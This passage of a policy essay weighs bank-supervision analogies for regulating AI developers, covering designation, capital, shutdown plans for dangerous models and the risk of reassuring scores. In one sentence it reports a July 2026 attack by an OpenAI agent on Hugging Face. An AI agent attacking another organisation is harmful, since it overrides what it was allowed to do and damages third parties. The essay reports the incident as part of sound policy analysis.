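FSOC can also designate systems that handle payments and settle trades, and eight have been designated continuously since 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*. These designations have probably lasted partly because the systems' importance is easier to demonstrate. If a clearing house stops working, its users may have no alternative that day, whereas the case for designating MetLife depended on a disputed account of how a run might unfold. The Commission may likewise find it easier to designate a model that thousands of businesses cannot quickly replace than one considered dangerous because of contested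 tests.

It would help if the law required the Commission to decide within, say, three months of an alert and to publish its reasons if it declined to act. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests borrowing from bank supervision instead. Examiners would routinely audit a developer's risk management and investigate further where necessary, for example by trying to repeat a surprising safety test. Staff who already knew the company would need less time to build a case.

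### Where the comparison breaks down

The Fed used nearly three decades of bank returns to estimate how capital affects a bank's chance of failure. AI has no comparable series of losses, though it has had serious incidents, such as the July 2026 attack by an OpenAI agent on the model-sharing company Hugging Face, which Stan mentions. Even a record with no disasters would be weak evidence that they are unlikely. If 100 models each ran for a year without a disaster, the yearly chance of one could still be 3% per model, because at that rate all 100 would avoid disaster about one time in twenty. A regulator can therefore say that one model needs more testing than another, but not how many hours of testing would halve the danger.

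Capital also absorbs losses whatever their cause. A bank can use the same $10 billion to cover bad mortgages or a fraud that nobody foresaw. AI developers usually have to anticipate a danger to guard against it, and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing against cyberattacks. Developers could hold insurance or contribute to a compensation fund, but money paid afterwards cannot reverse deaths. Mehta adds that AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can lend in an emergency.

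Authorities can sell a failing bank or convert its debt over a weekend. Mehta's equivalent for AI is a plan for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model. This could work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but not once the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone with a copy could keep using it. For models whose weights will be released, the important duties have to apply before release.

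Bank designation also starts from the company's distress, but an AI developer's model can help a criminal attack a hospital even when the developer is profitable. FSOC's power to designate a healthy company because of its activities is a closer parallel, but FSOC has never used it. *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jeff Schmid, the president of the Kansas City Fed, raised the separate question of developers' own finances in August. In November, Senator Adam Schiff called on Congress to rule out a taxpayer bailout of any AI company (Schiff, 2026). Financial criteria could help to assess the damage from a developer's bankruptcy, but they would be of little use in judging whether its models are safe.

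### Could the analogy do harm?

These differences could make bank-style AI rules do more harm than good. Mehta acknowledges the objection that ratios, tiers and buffers would look rigorous when applied to AI but lack the conditions that make them work in banking. Even a badly calculated surcharge leaves a bank with more capital, whereas a badly calculated AI score might provide only a reassuring label. Customers and officials might then take fewer precautions because a model was in a low tier. AI capabilities can also change within weeks, before supervisors have time to find the mistake.

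Mehta replies that the proposal copies the purpose of the bank rules, not their form, and treats the scores as tools to be tested and corrected in pilot exercises. This is a good defence of collecting the data, because reports of incidents and test results would be useful even if the first scores built from them were wrong. Bank supervisors also needed decades of reporting before they could measure the links between banks.

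It is a weaker defence of using the scores to relax safeguards, as Mehta's plan would do when AI progress slowed. Until experience shows that the scores predict harm, regulators would be safer using them only to add scrutiny. The lessons about thresholds hold without that evidence, because a developer just above a threshold has a reason to get below it whether or not it is set in the right place.
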